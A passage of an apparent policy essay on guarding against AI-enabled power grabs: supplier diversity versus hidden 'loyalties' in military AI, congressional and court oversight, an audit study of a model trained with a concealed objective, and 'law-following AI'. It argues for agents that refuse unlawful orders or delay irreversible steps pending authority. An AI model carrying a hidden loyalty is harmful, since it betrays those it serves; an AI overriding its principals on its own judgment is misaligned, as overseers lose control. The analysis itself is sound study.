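| A cap on the AI forces one person can direct | Commanders and the head of state | Legislature, courts and technical controls | Declare an emergency |

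Having several suppliers reduces the danger of a secret loyalty but makes refusal less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. With a single supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5%. With four suppliers of equal size, acting independently, that chance falls to about six in a million, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 19%. That one supplier would control a quarter of the force, which might be enough for a coup if the other systems did not intervene, so the safeguard depends on how those systems would respond.

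Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing to help with unlawful surveillance. The chance that every supplier refuses falls from 80% with one supplier to about 41% with four, and the government needs only one to agree. The Pentagon was in this position when it replaced Claude. Requiring two independent suppliers to take part in any large domestic surveillance programme would restore some of the lost protection, but it would also slow down lawful investigations.

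The dispute also shows how weak legislative oversight can be. The law behind one of the labels requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees and to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth notified the committees, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that his letters didn't describe any alternatives he had considered. A court stopped him, but only because the company had the money and the will to sue. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts, and it wants developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Experts would help a committee ask better questions, but they can't make a majority loyal to the executive pursue the answers.

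There is some experimental evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. An auditor therefore needs far more access than a company or an army would willingly give. The test was also easier than a real investigation might be, because nobody had removed the evidence from the training data, as a chief executive hiding a loyalty in a model would try to do.

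Giving several institutions access to AI is meant to prevent a president from having better AI than those who check him. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, agreed to make Claude available to the legislature and the judiciary as well as to executive agencies. After Trump's order in February, the GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. A parliament or court that relies on the executive to buy its AI could lose access during a confrontation with the executive, so it would be safer with its own contract and budget.

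The cap on AI forces is the hardest to reconcile with existing constitutions, many of which put one person in command of the whole army. A two-person rule for American nuclear launch crews stops a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch alone. A similar rule for military robots would protect a country from a disloyal colonel but not from its head of state. To constrain the head of state, a legislature would have to require someone else's approval before large numbers of robots could operate inside the country. That requirement would be easier to accept at home than on a foreign battlefield, where delay leads to deaths.

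Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on his way to power, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A leader can't abolish some of them alone, and efficient ones that officials already understand are harder to attack as red tape. Leaders may also consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. Finally, politicians who don't yet know who will control the strongest AI all have reason to want limits on whoever does. This last argument is persuasive only until one faction is confident of staying in office, so countries would have to adopt the safeguards well before they seem urgent.

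### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to refuse instructions that would break important laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which follow any order that serves their employer. They argue that the law restrains people mostly by threatening punishment, which works badly if the person giving the orders is immune or expects to win, and that an AI agent has no fear of prison. Legislators could instead place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person, and require governments to use only agents that meet those duties.

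This proposal answers the main complaint against Anthropic's position, because legislatures and courts would set the limits rather than a company. It would also block some of the most damaging requests. For example, an agent that followed Malian law would have kept the warrant check that the consultant in Bamako removed.

A law-following design gives less protection against a ruler who can change the law, or who uses legal powers only against his enemies. It also wouldn't stop an agency from buying commercial data to identify protesters, if the law allows that. A supplier's own limit covers a different danger. Anthropic's limit was meant for conduct that may be legal but shouldn't be, while O'Keefe and his co-authors are concerned with conduct that is already illegal.

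Agents would also have to judge legality quickly. When Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, officials at several departments obeyed within hours. An AI agent handling the Treasury's contracts that afternoon could hardly have known whether the order was legal. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures about a month later and took six months to reach a final ruling that the Treasury and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully. A second court then upheld a related measure under a different law. If the agent had refused every doubtful order, the government would have struggled to function, and if it had obeyed until a judge intervened, it would have done no better than the officials.

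A more practical design would have the agent treat reversible and irreversible steps differently. It could suspend a contract at once, because the department can restore it later. But it could ask for written legal authority before deleting records or dismissing staff, and send a copy of the order to an inspector outside the department. Conscientious officials have long used this kind of delay. It gives a court time to act, unless the ruler has already replaced the judges or the inspector.
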